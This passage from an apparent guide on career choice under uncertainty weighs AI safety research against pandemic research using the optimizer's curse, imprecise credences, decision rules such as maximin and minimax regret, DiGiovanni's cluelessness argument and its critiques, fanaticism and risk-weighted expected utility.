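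Better research helped much more than a portfolio. Cutting the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates from 200 lives to 50 raised the number of lives saved per million dollars from 85 to 181. In that model, a donor with $100 million should be willing to spend up to $53 million of it on reducing the errors that much. Real donors face different numbers, but the calculation shows how much good can be lost by relying on noisy estimates.

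The curse was also weaker when the evaluator made the same errors about every charity. For example, someone who overestimates the value of the future will overrate both safety research and pandemic research aimed at preventing extinction, but this alone won't change which of the two looks better.

### Are estimates of extinction risk 50,000 times too high?

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), titotal applied the same idea to extinction threats. A simulated researcher examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities of causing extinction start at 1 in 10 million, and threats that are ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The researcher's estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time, a spread that titotal based on how much experts disagree. In the median run, the researcher overestimates the threat that looks most dangerous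 by a factor of about 60,000.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. With only ten threats, the factor falls to about 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the typical error multiplies the factor by about 100. By combining extreme settings, titotal could produce anything from an underestimate to a trillionfold overestimate, and did not claim that 50,000 was precise.

The median also overstates how much the correction matters for expected value, which depends on the average. Under the default settings, a threat that the researcher puts at 1% has a median true probability of about 1 in 3 million. But a few such threats are dangerous, which raises the average to about 1 in 85,000. For someone maximising expected value, the 1% estimate is therefore about 850 times too high, rather than about 30,000 times as the median implies.

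Even the figure of 850 depends on an assumption that rules out most serious threats in advance. Under that assumption, the chance that any of the 100 simulated threats has a true probability above 1% is only about 1 in 1,000. Jack_S, a commenter on *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, objected to this and to the fact that the simulated researchers never learn from evidence. Jack_S also argued that several people had identified the danger from AI independently, often before anyone ranked threats. But titotal thinks the people who study such risks have influenced one another so much that they could easily share an early mistake.

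Another commenter, dan.pandori, thought the model made the errors too large and the real differences between threats too small. For instance, pooling many people's estimates should remove some of the error. When titotal reran the model with smaller errors and larger real differences, the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100.

The comparison between different kinds of threat is more relevant to the PhD. In one version, half the threats were speculative, with estimates typically off by a factor of 100, and the rest were better understood, with estimates typically off by a factor of ten. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was really a quarter as dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal argues that someone who made those estimates but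 considered the AI figure much less reliable could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the bigger threat.

This would follow only if both kinds of threat had the same distribution of true probabilities, as the simulation assumes. Someone with a specific reason to expect more danger from AI than from the average threat should start from a different prior.

### Whether anyone can defend a prior

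Chris Smith, a former GiveWell research analyst, doubts that people can correct such estimates. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), Smith accepts that shrinkage may work well for an organisation with records of many past estimates and what the projects achieved, but nobody has such records for most speculative causes. Assigning equal probabilities to every possibility doesn't solve the problem, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

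Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, suggested relying on an intuitive prior without trying to write it down. Smith replied that anyone who really has a prior can describe it and do the calculation, and that Karnofsky was therefore recommending ordinary good judgement under a mathematical name. Smith advises people to learn more about the subject, prefer options that look good under several different models, and support work whose results they can measure soon.

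One critic of the essay answered that any particular prior is as hard to attack as to defend, and that excessive caution is also an error. Someone who penalises uncertainty too heavily will predictably choose reliable options that do less good. Taking an estimate at face value, without a prior, gives the same result as setting α to 1, which is correct only if true values vary so widely that the error in the estimate hardly matters. Another commenter pointed out that preferring options that pass many models' tests also selects for overrated ones, since some options will pass by luck.

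Smith is right that formal corrections are hard to carry out. In reply to the essay, GiveWell said that it had looked for a quantitative adjustment for the curse and found nothing promising. It does adjust some estimates individually. For example, it cut its estimate of the benefits of treating children for parasitic worms by a factor of about eight, because most of the evidence came from a single trial. Nobody has run a trial of whether a career in safety research prevents extinction. That is a reason for the PhD to discount the estimated benefits of such a career, but it doesn't determine how large the discount should be.

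The disagreement is partly about which options to group together. Jim Buhler, another commenter on titotal's post, noted that someone who has studied many global health programmes has good reason to doubt that a new one will be 1,000 times better than the rest. This experience is much less clearly relevant to work on extinction risk, which could plausibly be far better or far worse.

### A career that rests on one model

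The PhD is comparing only two jobs, but other people compared many problems before recommending AI safety. Some of the overestimation from that selection therefore carries over into the PhD's comparison, especially if the PhD's model shares their assumptions.

Suppose the PhD averages the four advisers' answers, getting a value of 3.1 units for safety research, and thinks this estimate has an error of 2. The estimate for pandemic research is 1 unit with an error of 0.25. If jobs of this kind have an average value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, shrinking both estimates toward that average gives about 1.02 units for safety research and 0.97 for pandemic research, which nearly eliminates safety research's threefold advantage.

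The correction should apply to the estimated value of the whole job, because errors in tractability or personal contribution can be as large as errors in the probability of catastrophe. It should also apply only to doubts that the estimate doesn't already include. If an adviser says 10% after allowing for how often alarming predictions fail, the PhD would count that doubt twice by discounting the figure again for the same reason.

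A second model helps if it is independent of the first. If an independent model with an error of the same size also gave 3.1 units, the average of the two would have an error of about 1.4 units, and the corrected value of safety research would rise to about 1.4 units, clearly above pandemic research. The corrected value would barely change if the second model relied on the same assumptions as the first.

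When the PhD compares projects within AI safety, the errors in the estimates may be similar in size. Shrinking all the estimates by the same fraction would not change their order. The comparison with pandemic research depends much more on the prior. With a single model and a prior standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, safety research is worth about 0.65 units and pandemic research 0.9. With a standard deviation of 2, the values are about 1.8 and 1. A PhD who can't defend one of these priors over the other needs a way to choose that doesn't depend on a single prior.

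## Choosing without a single probability

A PhD who can't defend a single prior, or a single way of pooling the advisers' answers, can keep the whole range of answers and look for a rule that compares the two jobs across that range. Decision theorists have proposed many such rules, but four of the best known don't all lead to the same choice.

### Sets of probabilities

A set of probabilities can represent ambiguity by including every value the evidence does not rule out. For the PhD, that is every p from 0.1% to 50%. The expected value of safety research then ranges from 0.02 to 10 units, while pandemic research is worth 1 unit whatever p is.

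Someone who uses a set of probabilities gives the values no weights, so they can't average them. If they instead thought every value was equally likely, they could average them, get about 25%, and choose safety research.

A set of probabilities can explain the bets on the two urns that no single probability could. Suppose someone thinks the chance of drawing black from the uncounted urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, and a winning bet pays 100 units. A bet on black from that urn is worth between 30 and 70 units, and so is a bet on white. Either bet on the counted urn is worth 50. A person who judges each bet by its lowest value will prefer the counted urn whichever colour wins. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which can arise even when all probabilities are known.

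The set can also contain whole opinions instead of separate numbers. In an earlier example, two advisers both favoured safety research, one with p at 50% and a removable share of the risk of 10%, the other with p at 10% and a removable share of 80%. If the PhD takes a separate range for each number and allows any combination, the value of safety research runs from 0.4 to 16 units, and pandemic research may be better. The low figure combines the second adviser's p with the first adviser's removable share, a combination neither adviser believes.

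### Four rules and their verdicts

Under maximin expected value, the PhD finds the lowest expected value each job could have, then chooses the job with the highest minimum. Safety research could be worth as little as 0.02 units, so the PhD would choose pandemic research.

The α-maximin rule also considers the best case. It scores each option as

α × highest expected value + (1 − α) × lowest expected value,

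where α is between 0 and 1. (Some writers attach α to the worst case instead.) An α below 0.5 represents ambiguity aversion, and an α of zero gives ordinary maximin. Safety research scores 0.02 + 9.98 × α, which exceeds 1 once α is above about 0.1.

A job's regret at a given p is how much less it is worth than the better job at that p. Minimax regret picks the job whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 0.98 units for safety research, when p is 0.1%, and 9 units for pandemic research, when p is 50%, so the rule picks safety research.

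Maximality rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Safety research is better above 5% and pandemic research below it, so maximality permits both.

| Rule | Safety research | Pandemic research | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (lowest value) | 0.02 | 1 | Pandemic research |
| α-maximin with α = 0.05 | 0.52 | 1 | Pandemic research |
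| α-maximin with α = 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 | Safety research |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.98 | 9 | Safety research |
| Maximality | Better above 5% | Better below 5% | Either |

### What the rules assume

Maximin makes sense against an opponent who will choose the least favourable probability, but the PhD has no such opponent. Because maximin ignores everything above the minimum, it would still pick pandemic research if the most worried adviser's figures made safety research worth a million units. It can also judge the two jobs by incompatible assumptions. If a catastrophe would wipe out the benefits of pandemic research, that job is worth 1 − p units. Its lowest value is then 0.5 units, at p = 50%, while the lowest value of safety research is 0.02 units, at p = 0.1%. Maximin compares these two values, although p can't be both 50% and 0.1%.

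With α-maximin, the PhD has to defend a value of α instead of a value of p, and no evidence about AI bears on α. In this example, the rule gives the same choice as a single credence would, so someone with an α of 0.25 chooses as if p were 12.6%. Only a person who is very averse to ambiguity, with an α below 0.1, would choose pandemic research.

Minimax regret also amounts to using a single credence when only these two jobs are available. It picks whichever is better at the midpoint of the range, about 25%. Its best-known fault is that adding an option that isn't chosen can change the choice between the others. Suppose the PhD could also take a job speeding up the use of AI in medicine, worth 12 units if p is 0.1% and −2 units if p is 50%. The largest regrets are now 11.98 for safety research, 11 for pandemic research and 12 for the medical job. Under this rule the PhD should turn down the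 medical job, but its availability changes the choice from safety research to pandemic research.

Maximality assumes the least, so it rarely settles a choice. A single dissenting estimate can stop it from ruling out an option. If a thousand advisers put the probability of AI catastrophe at 50% and one put it at 4%, maximality would still permit pandemic research.

All four rules depend only on the lowest and highest estimates. If the PhD dropped the most worried adviser, the highest estimate would be 10%. The largest regrets would then be almost equal, at 0.98 and 1, and the switching point for α would rise from about 0.1 to about 0.5. Dropping the most sceptical adviser would change much less, because a job worth 0.2 units in the worst case is nearly as unattractive as one worth 0.02. The PhD therefore has to decide whether the highest estimate is credible enough to include, since there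 is no way to include it in the set but give it less weight.

The verdicts also depend on whether the PhD is averse to ambiguity about how much good they add, which the figures above measure, or about how well the world goes overall. Suppose the PhD applies maximin to how well the world goes, and a catastrophe would destroy 4,000,000 units of value, as in the earlier illustration. The worst case is then p = 50% whichever job the PhD takes, with an expected loss of about 2,000,000 units. Safety research reduces that loss by 10 units and pandemic research by 1, so maximin picks safety research. An ambiguity-averse person who wants to make sure the world is safe therefore has a reason to work on AI, while one who mainly wants to avoid making no difference has a reason to work on something else.

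### When the work may do harm

So far, the PhD has been unsure only about how much good safety research does. Will MacAskill (2019), a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, gave an example in which it is unclear even whether the effect is good or bad. In *Ask Me Anything*, a question-and-answer session, a reader had asked him for the best argument against strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions.

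In the example, Jane is deciding whether to join the AI safety team at DeepMind, a company that develops advanced AI. She is confident that speeding up AI development would be bad, but doesn't know whether taking the job would speed it up or slow it down. Her credence that the job would speed it up is the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6, rather than a single number.

If slowing development would do as much good, G, as speeding it up would do harm, the job is worth

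(1 − 2q) × G,

where q is the probability that Jane speeds development up. This runs from −0.2G to +0.2G. Maximin tells Jane to turn the job down, minimax regret leaves the two choices exactly tied, and maximality permits both. MacAskill uses a "Liberal" rule, which permits any action that is best on at least one probability in the set, and it also lets Jane do either. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because a larger G makes the possible harm larger too. MacAskill's worry is that longtermists with imprecise credences will find nearly every serious option permissible.

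The same doubt would change the PhD's results considerably. If safety research has between a 40% and a 60% chance of doing harm as large as its intended benefit, its value runs from −2 units to +2. Its largest regret is then 3 units, compared with 1 for pandemic research, so the minimax-regret choice becomes pandemic research. An α-maximiser would need an α above 0.75, rather than above 0.1, to choose safety research.

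A commenter on the session objected that Jane's range is suspiciously convenient because it is centred exactly on 50%. If it ran from 0.4 to 0.55, both its midpoint and minimax regret would favour taking the job. The commenter also rejected imprecise credences in general, citing evidence in Jeffrey Friedman's book *War and Chance* that coarsening probabilities makes forecasts worse. This is a good reason to use precise numbers for questions like the ones about international politics in the book, but it is weaker evidence about Jane's case, because nobody will ever be able to score her forecast of how one hire affected the long-run future.

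MacAskill had also said that thousands of considerations point each way for any action. The commenter replied that people who say this never produce the thousands, and that a serious attempt to list the important ones usually gives a manageable number. For her own job, Jane could list whether the team's work makes products easier to release, whether the company would otherwise hire someone less careful, and whether her presence would make the company more or less likely to delay a dangerous system. Each of these questions is easier to investigate than whether she would speed up AI.

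MacAskill suggested comparing actions period by period. His rule favours one action over another if it does more expected good during some period under every probability in the set, and there is no period in which the other does more under every probability. This could favour pandemic research that will clearly save lives in the next decade over safety research whose long-run effects might be good or bad. MacAskill thought the rule matched how people think but would be hard to justify in theory. For one thing, it lets a small, certain benefit outweigh a possible effect of any size if it is unclear whether that effect would be good or bad.

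### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two ways people can fail to foresee the consequences of an action. In simple cases, they have no reason to expect the unforeseen effects to be good rather than bad. Holding a door open may change whom a stranger meets and marries, but nothing suggests that this will make history better or worse, so it is reasonable to ignore that possibility. In complex cases like Jane's, people have real reasons to expect good effects and real reasons to expect bad ones, and they don't know how to weigh them.

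Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that this problem affects every attempt to do the most good. People who want to benefit everyone equally, wherever and whenever they live, can't think of many of the futures that matter to them, and can describe the rest only in broad categories.

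The argument replaces ordinary expected value, which uses a single probability distribution, with a version that uses a set of them. One category of outcomes might be "misaligned AI takes over", which covers both futures in which AI leaves humanity nothing and futures in which it leaves humanity 1% of the reachable universe. The evidence doesn't determine how to weigh these, so the set includes one distribution that weights them 80 to 20 and another that weights them 20 to 80. A catch-all category contains everything nobody has thought of. Each distribution gives a strategy a different expected value. The comparison rule is essentially maximality: one strategy is better than another only if its expected value is higher on every distribution.

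DiGiovanni then argues that the ranges must be very wide, partly because the considerations people discover aren't a random sample of those that exist. Someone who likes to act may notice more reasons in favour of acting, and a community whose members read the same authors will share blind spots. A campaigner for the welfare of digital minds might learn that the campaign could help hostile AI systems win public sympathy. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to decide whether the campaigner should then expect the considerations they haven't discovered to be bad too, or how bad. Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't solve the problem, because each category still contains many very different futures.

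The main worked example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they are trying to. DiGiovanni supposes that a project might lower the probability that AI disempowers humanity and colonises space by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1, for instance by making companies complacent. DiGiovanni made these numbers up to illustrate the argument that nobody can justify a narrower range.

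The project is robustly good only if changing the target in the intended direction would be good, which DiGiovanni calls outcome robustness. It must also achieve that change without doing greater damage elsewhere, which is implementation robustness. DiGiovanni doubts both. It isn't obvious to an impartial altruist that a universe colonised by humans would be better than one colonised by AI, and a project that makes AI takeover less likely might make a great-power war more likely.

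Greaves and MacAskill argue for narrower ranges. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how easily such work can backfire. The dispute is therefore partly about AI projects and their side effects, which formal decision theory can't settle.

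The conclusion is that impartial altruists have no reason to prefer one strategy to another on the basis of its total consequences. This does not mean that all strategies are equally good. If the PhD thought the two jobs were exactly equal, a $100 donation to a good cause by one of the employers would settle the choice, but it would not if the jobs were incomparable. The argument also applies to pandemic research, so a PhD who accepts it has no new reason to move into that field.

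*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* applies a similar idea to careers. It argues that safety work might prevent extinction or perpetuate astronomical suffering, and that nobody has reliable estimates of how likely either is.

### Replies to the argument

DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, also called *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises, all of which critics have attacked. The normative premise is that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, one must in some sense expect that an idealised version of oneself would give it the higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that people whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse can't have that expectation. The empirical premise is that everyone's understanding is too coarse.

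One objection is that the argument would make ordinary life impossible. Halstead (2019) raised it against an earlier version of the problem, in a comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*. Similar reasoning seems to apply to decisions about one's own interests, yet Halstead still intended to look before crossing the road. DiGiovanni answers that unawareness comes in degrees. Estimates about crossing a road are imprecise too, but every reasonable estimate supports the same choice. This distinction is fair for roads but harder to apply to intermediate cases, such as whether a new safety test will reduce accidents over the next five years. Most of the PhD's projects would aim first at results of that kind.

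DiGiovanni rejects the common assumption that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because we have specific reasons to suspect biases in both directions and no reason to think they balance exactly. Someone who uses precise probabilities can answer that they need only a best estimate of the net effect, not an exact balance, and that zero is a natural estimate if they can't tell whether the net effect is positive or negative.

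Those who argue for acting on one's best guess reject imprecise credences altogether. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, argues that people in these situations have credences that are fragile rather than imprecise. A fragile credence is a single number that a little more evidence or thought could change. Fragility is a reason to investigate before committing, but a person who has to decide can still use the number to choose an option. Similarly, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) distinguishes finding a question difficult from claiming that nobody could form a reasonable judgement about it however carefully they looked, and argues that the second claim is far too strong to accept in advance.

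DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* responds that rationality doesn't always require a determinate answer. If many numbers fit the evidence equally well and lead to different decisions, acting on one of them is arbitrary. But the PhD has to take some job, so in practice it matters whether a carefully considered guess is more likely to be right than no guess. DiGiovanni's point about biased discovery is the most serious reason to doubt this, because a biased guess could be worse than chance. However, nobody has shown that the bias has this effect on people's actual guesses.

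Acting on a best guess makes it possible to rank the options again, but safety research may not rank first. If the best guess is that the research has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, the break-even point rises to 25%, and only the most worried of the four advisers would favour safety research. The PhD should scrutinise pandemic research in the same way, since work on pathogens can also backfire.

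Elliott Thornley's reply to DiGiovanni, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), accepts imprecise credences and shows that they rule out more options than DiGiovanni thinks. Thornley imagines a claim so obscure that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 people if the claim is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Maximality permits saving the one person, because neither bet is better at every probability in that range. But you could flip a coin to decide which bet to take. That saves 50 people in expectation whatever the probability, so saving one person for certain is a mistake.

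The same can happen to a PhD who looks for a compromise. Suppose a third job combines a little AI work with a little pandemic work and is worth 0.5 + 8 × p units. Pandemic research is better than this job when p is below 6.25%, and safety research is better than it when p is above about 4.2%. Neither is better at every p, so maximality permits the compromise, even though it is never the best of the three. A lottery with a 45% chance of safety research and a 55% chance of pandemic research is worth 0.55 + 9 × p, which is better than the compromise at every p.

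Thornley concludes that choosing an action is wrong if no probability in the set makes it best, and permissible if some probability makes it uniquely best. Clueless people should therefore pick a probability from their set and use it to maximise expected value. This rules out the PhD's compromise job but doesn't decide between the other two, because picking 1% leads to pandemic research and picking 10% leads to safety research.

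It is also hard to tell which real actions the rule excludes. Thornley proposed comparing an action with slight variations, such as donations of $4.99 and $5.01 instead of $5, but conceded in the comments that this test doesn't work. Jesse Clifton, a judge in the competition for which Thornley wrote the essay, raised the separate problem that you may prefer the coin flip to a safe option beforehand, but no longer prefer the bet it picked to the safe option once the coin has landed.

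The competition, held in August 2026, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announced that Thornley had won first prize. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to the way maximality lets one dissenting probability turn a clear preference into complete indeterminacy. Vinding argued that one option can be better than another to some degree. As Aldred and Tremlett explain, one of Vinding's formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. For the PhD, this gives

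(5.01 − 1) / (4.99 + 0) = 0.80

in favour of safety research.

That number depends on what the PhD counts in each range. If both ranges include the expected loss from a catastrophe that would destroy 4,000,000 units, the difference between the midpoints stays the same, but the ranges become enormously wide and the score falls to about 0.000002. In other cases, adding the same background to both options can reverse the result. One judge considered this a serious fault in a measure of which action is better, and doubted that anyone could say where real ranges end.

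Another prize-winning essay defended bracketing, the idea that people should base decisions on the consequences they aren't clueless about. In the essay's version, you consider each affected person separately and ignore those for whom you can't tell which action is better. This resembles MacAskill's comparison of periods, but with people instead. A judge who liked the approach was still pessimistic that it would guide action, since even a donation for malaria nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

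The judges received 76 essays and reported that none had significantly changed their minds, so they did not award an additional prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and the other two had also worked on cluelessness. Tremlett (2026), in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, says that entries could in principle influence the priorities of Macroscopic Ventures, which paid for the prizes, though the bar for this is high.

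A more practical reply is that people lose nothing by assuming the argument is wrong, because if it is right, no action is better than any other. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) sets out this reply and acknowledges DiGiovanni's answer that people also have reasons that don't depend on total consequences, such as being honest and compassionate, and that these should decide when impartial reasons favour no option. For the PhD, the reply works best when both jobs are honest work that hurts nobody in any obvious way. It doesn't justify taking a job that seems wrong on other grounds because a speculative calculation favours it.

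### Work that looks good under many models

In the debate over the optimizer's curse, Chris Smith advised preferring options that look good under several different models. Whether this lets someone act without choosing among probabilities depends on what the options are compared with. Both of the PhD's jobs look better than doing nothing at every p from 0.1% to 50%, but neither looks better than the other across that whole range.

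Counting how many advisers favour each job doesn't help much. The four are split evenly, and a loss of 0.98 units would count the same as a loss of 9.

The advice is more useful for finding new options. Suppose the PhD could work on defences against pathogens that people design with AI, and that this job is worth 0.9 + 4 × p units. At p = 0.1%, it is about a tenth of a unit worse than ordinary pandemic research. At p = 50%, it is worth 2.9 units, nearly three times as much as ordinary pandemic research. Unlike the compromise job, it is the best of the three when p is between 2.5% and about 5.6%.

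Pandemic research is still the best option under maximin, and safety research is still the best under minimax regret, though most people would probably call the new job the robust choice. The new job is best under the α-maximin rule only if α is between about 0.05 and 0.11. At the advisers' arithmetic mean of 15.3%, it is worth 1.5 units, half as much as safety research. Someone who chooses it for its robustness gives up value under the more worried models, and should be willing to say why a smaller loss under the sceptical ones justifies that.

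The PhD's models may also agree only because they share an assumption, for example that an AI company will use a new safety technique to make its existing systems safer. If the company instead uses the technique to justify releasing a more dangerous system sooner, all the models will be wrong. Before relying on their agreement, the PhD should look for a model in which the project does harm, and ask people who know the company how plausible that model is.

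## Risk aversion and tiny chances of making a difference

A PhD who has settled on a single probability of AI catastrophe could still hesitate to work on preventing it, because any one researcher will almost certainly not make the difference. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason to do something else.

### Two probabilities

The probability that a catastrophe happens may be large. The probability that one researcher prevents it is tiny on almost any estimate. In the earlier breakdown of the PhD's formula, further research could remove half the risk, and one more person would remove a hundred-thousandth of that half. The PhD's own chance of preventing a catastrophe is therefore

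p × 0.5 × 0.00001 = p × 0.000005.

If p is 10%, this comes to 1 in 2 million. Even for the adviser who says 50%, it is 1 in 400,000, slightly less than the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The student who compared safety research with donations implicitly used similar odds, about 1 in 55 million with the mistaken estimate of p and 1 in 1.7 million with the corrected one.

People who dismiss AI safety as a bet on a tiny probability may mean the chance of a catastrophe or the PhD's personal chance of preventing one. Three of the four advisers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% or more, and people insure against much less likely events. The PhD's chance of preventing one is tiny, but it can still be worth a lot in expectation. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, a 1-in-2-million chance of preventing it saves 4,000 lives on average, without counting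 anyone in the future.

### Fanaticism

Multiplying tiny chances by huge stakes can lead to strange recommendations. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bednets, which will certainly save one life, or fund speculative physics, which has a minute chance of letting blissful minds exist forever in the far future. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the physics has the higher expected value, and this would remain true if the bednets saved a billion lives.

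In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some prize is big enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the sure benefit. Wilkinson accepts this view, which most people find absurd, because the alternatives look worse.

One of the arguments is easiest to see in a story from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with 99.9% probability. You accept. The devil then offers 100 years, with the chance of success cut by another 0.1%, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

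Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory accepts every swap of a slightly lower probability for a much larger prize. A timid theory refuses at least one such swap, however much larger the prize. A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

Timidity is hard to justify, though it sounds sensible. The most natural justification puts an upper limit on value, so that extra happy years or lives eventually add almost nothing. But then the value of helping people today depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, ending extreme poverty would hardly matter. Wilkinson similarly argues that a donor might have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before choosing a charity.

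Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness has its own problems, since it conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another and implies that any chance of an infinite reward is better than any finite good. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds that rejecting fanaticism in full generality also contradicts very plausible principles, but that a positive argument for even a weak version of fanaticism needs more contentious assumptions.

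The PhD needs to know whether a 1 in 2 million chance is too small to act on. Answering that doesn't require resolving this dispute, since a theory can recommend taking a bet at 1 in 2 million and refusing one at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers and mathematicians have proposed ignoring any probability below a threshold. According to a forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 and the Marquis de Condorcet 1 in 144,768. Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the idea, calls the threshold "subjective within reason". The PhD's 1 in 2 million chance of making a difference is below both historical figures, while all four advisers' estimates of catastrophe are above them. Whether the rule counts against the PhD therefore depends on which probability the threshold applies to.

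Monton uses a threshold because we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect a 1-in-a-trillion chance to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, whose long shots will produce good results overall. That reply is weaker for AI safety than for most good causes. The law of large numbers needs many independent bets, but safety researchers are mostly making the same one, so nearly all of them will fail if the field does.

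Applying the threshold to the whole field changes the answer. If p is 10% and research could halve it, the field has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, far above anyone's threshold. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) considers this collective view. The summary gives a deliberately conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. Coefficient Giving plans to spend roughly $1 billion in 2026.

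The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the collective. If each person has a 1-in-2-million chance and the chances simply add up, a lab needs 14 researchers to pass Condorcet's threshold. It is hard to believe that hiring the fourteenth makes everyone else's work worthwhile. The same problem arises for one person, because a whole career might pass a threshold even if no single year of it does.

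Thresholds also give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an even chance of ten happy years covers a vast number of slightly different decades, each with a minute probability. Someone who ignored all of them would see no value in the offer. They suggest a better version, tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives almost no weight to the extreme ends. This barely changes the PhD's reasoning when applied to how the world goes. An AI catastrophe with a 10% chance is much too likely to fall in the discounted tail, so a small reduction in that 10% still counts. But tail discounting has a serious flaw, according to the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, because a clever trader could get its followers to pay for something they could have kept for free.

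### Risk-weighted expected utility

A less drastic approach is to keep small probabilities but give them less weight. In expected value theory, a 40% chance of something good always gets a weight of 0.4. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may give it less weight than that and give more to the worse outcome.

In Buchak's example, a day at the beach is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The expected value is

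0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

The same sum can be built up in steps. You are certain to get at least 2. You have an 80% chance of getting 1 more than that, and a 40% chance of a further 3:

2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

Buchak's theory applies a risk function r to the probabilities in the second version. If r squares them, 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.4 becomes 0.16, and the day is worth

2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

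The guaranteed part keeps its full value, and less likely improvements get less weight. When r(p) = p, the theory gives ordinary expected value.

This doesn't get rid of fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas note that the risk-weighted value of a prize is r(p) times its utility, so it can still grow without limit if utility can. For someone who squares probabilities, a 1-in-2-million chance of a prize beats a sure gain of 1 unit once the prize exceeds 4 trillion units, compared with 2 million units for someone who is risk-neutral.

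### A bad world or a wasted career

As with ambiguity, risk aversion can push the PhD in opposite directions, depending on whether they fear an AI catastrophe or a career that achieves nothing. The table applies the squaring function to each attitude, assuming that a catastrophe would destroy 4,000,000 units of good.

| Credence in catastrophe | PhD's chance of preventing it | Expected value | Averse to a bad world | Averse to making no difference |
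|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 200 million | 0.02 units | 0.04 units | 0.0000000001 units |
| 1% | 1 in 20 million | 0.2 units | 0.4 units | 0.00000001 units |
| 10% | 1 in 2 million | 2 units | 3.6 units | 0.000001 units |
| 50% | 1 in 400,000 | 10 units | 10 units | 0.000025 units |

For someone averse to a bad world, the squaring applies to 1 − p, the chance that the world avoids catastrophe. A small reduction in p is then worth 2(1 − p) times as much as it was without squaring, which nearly doubles the value of safety research when p is small. If pandemic research still adds 1 unit whatever happens with AI, the break-even value of p falls from 5% to about 2.6%.

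Someone averse to making no difference squares the PhD's own tiny chance of making one, which leaves safety research almost worthless at every p. Pandemic research also loses value if its success is uncertain, but much less. A 1% chance of doing 100 units of good is worth 0.01 units after squaring the probability, 10,000 times the value of safety research at p = 10%.

The same aversion makes donors spread their money around. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe a donor choosing between two health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the donation might reduce the chance of achieving nothing to 25%, but it does slightly less good in expectation than giving everything to the better charity. (Diminishing returns are a separate reason to split.)

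### The case against caring about one's own difference

Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude isn't benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. They accept that people may have other legitimate aims, but they think many people who are trying to be benevolent adopt this attitude without noticing.

In one of their examples, Jon hears of a landslide and can help with the rescue. If the landslide is severe, Jon will save 6 people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, Jon will save 2 and 1 other will die. A person who mainly wants to make a big difference would hope for the severe landslide. That hope does no harm, because Jon can't choose how severe the landslide is. Two of their other cases involve real choices.

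In the first, someone is about to flip a fair coin, and the numbers show how good the world will be.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

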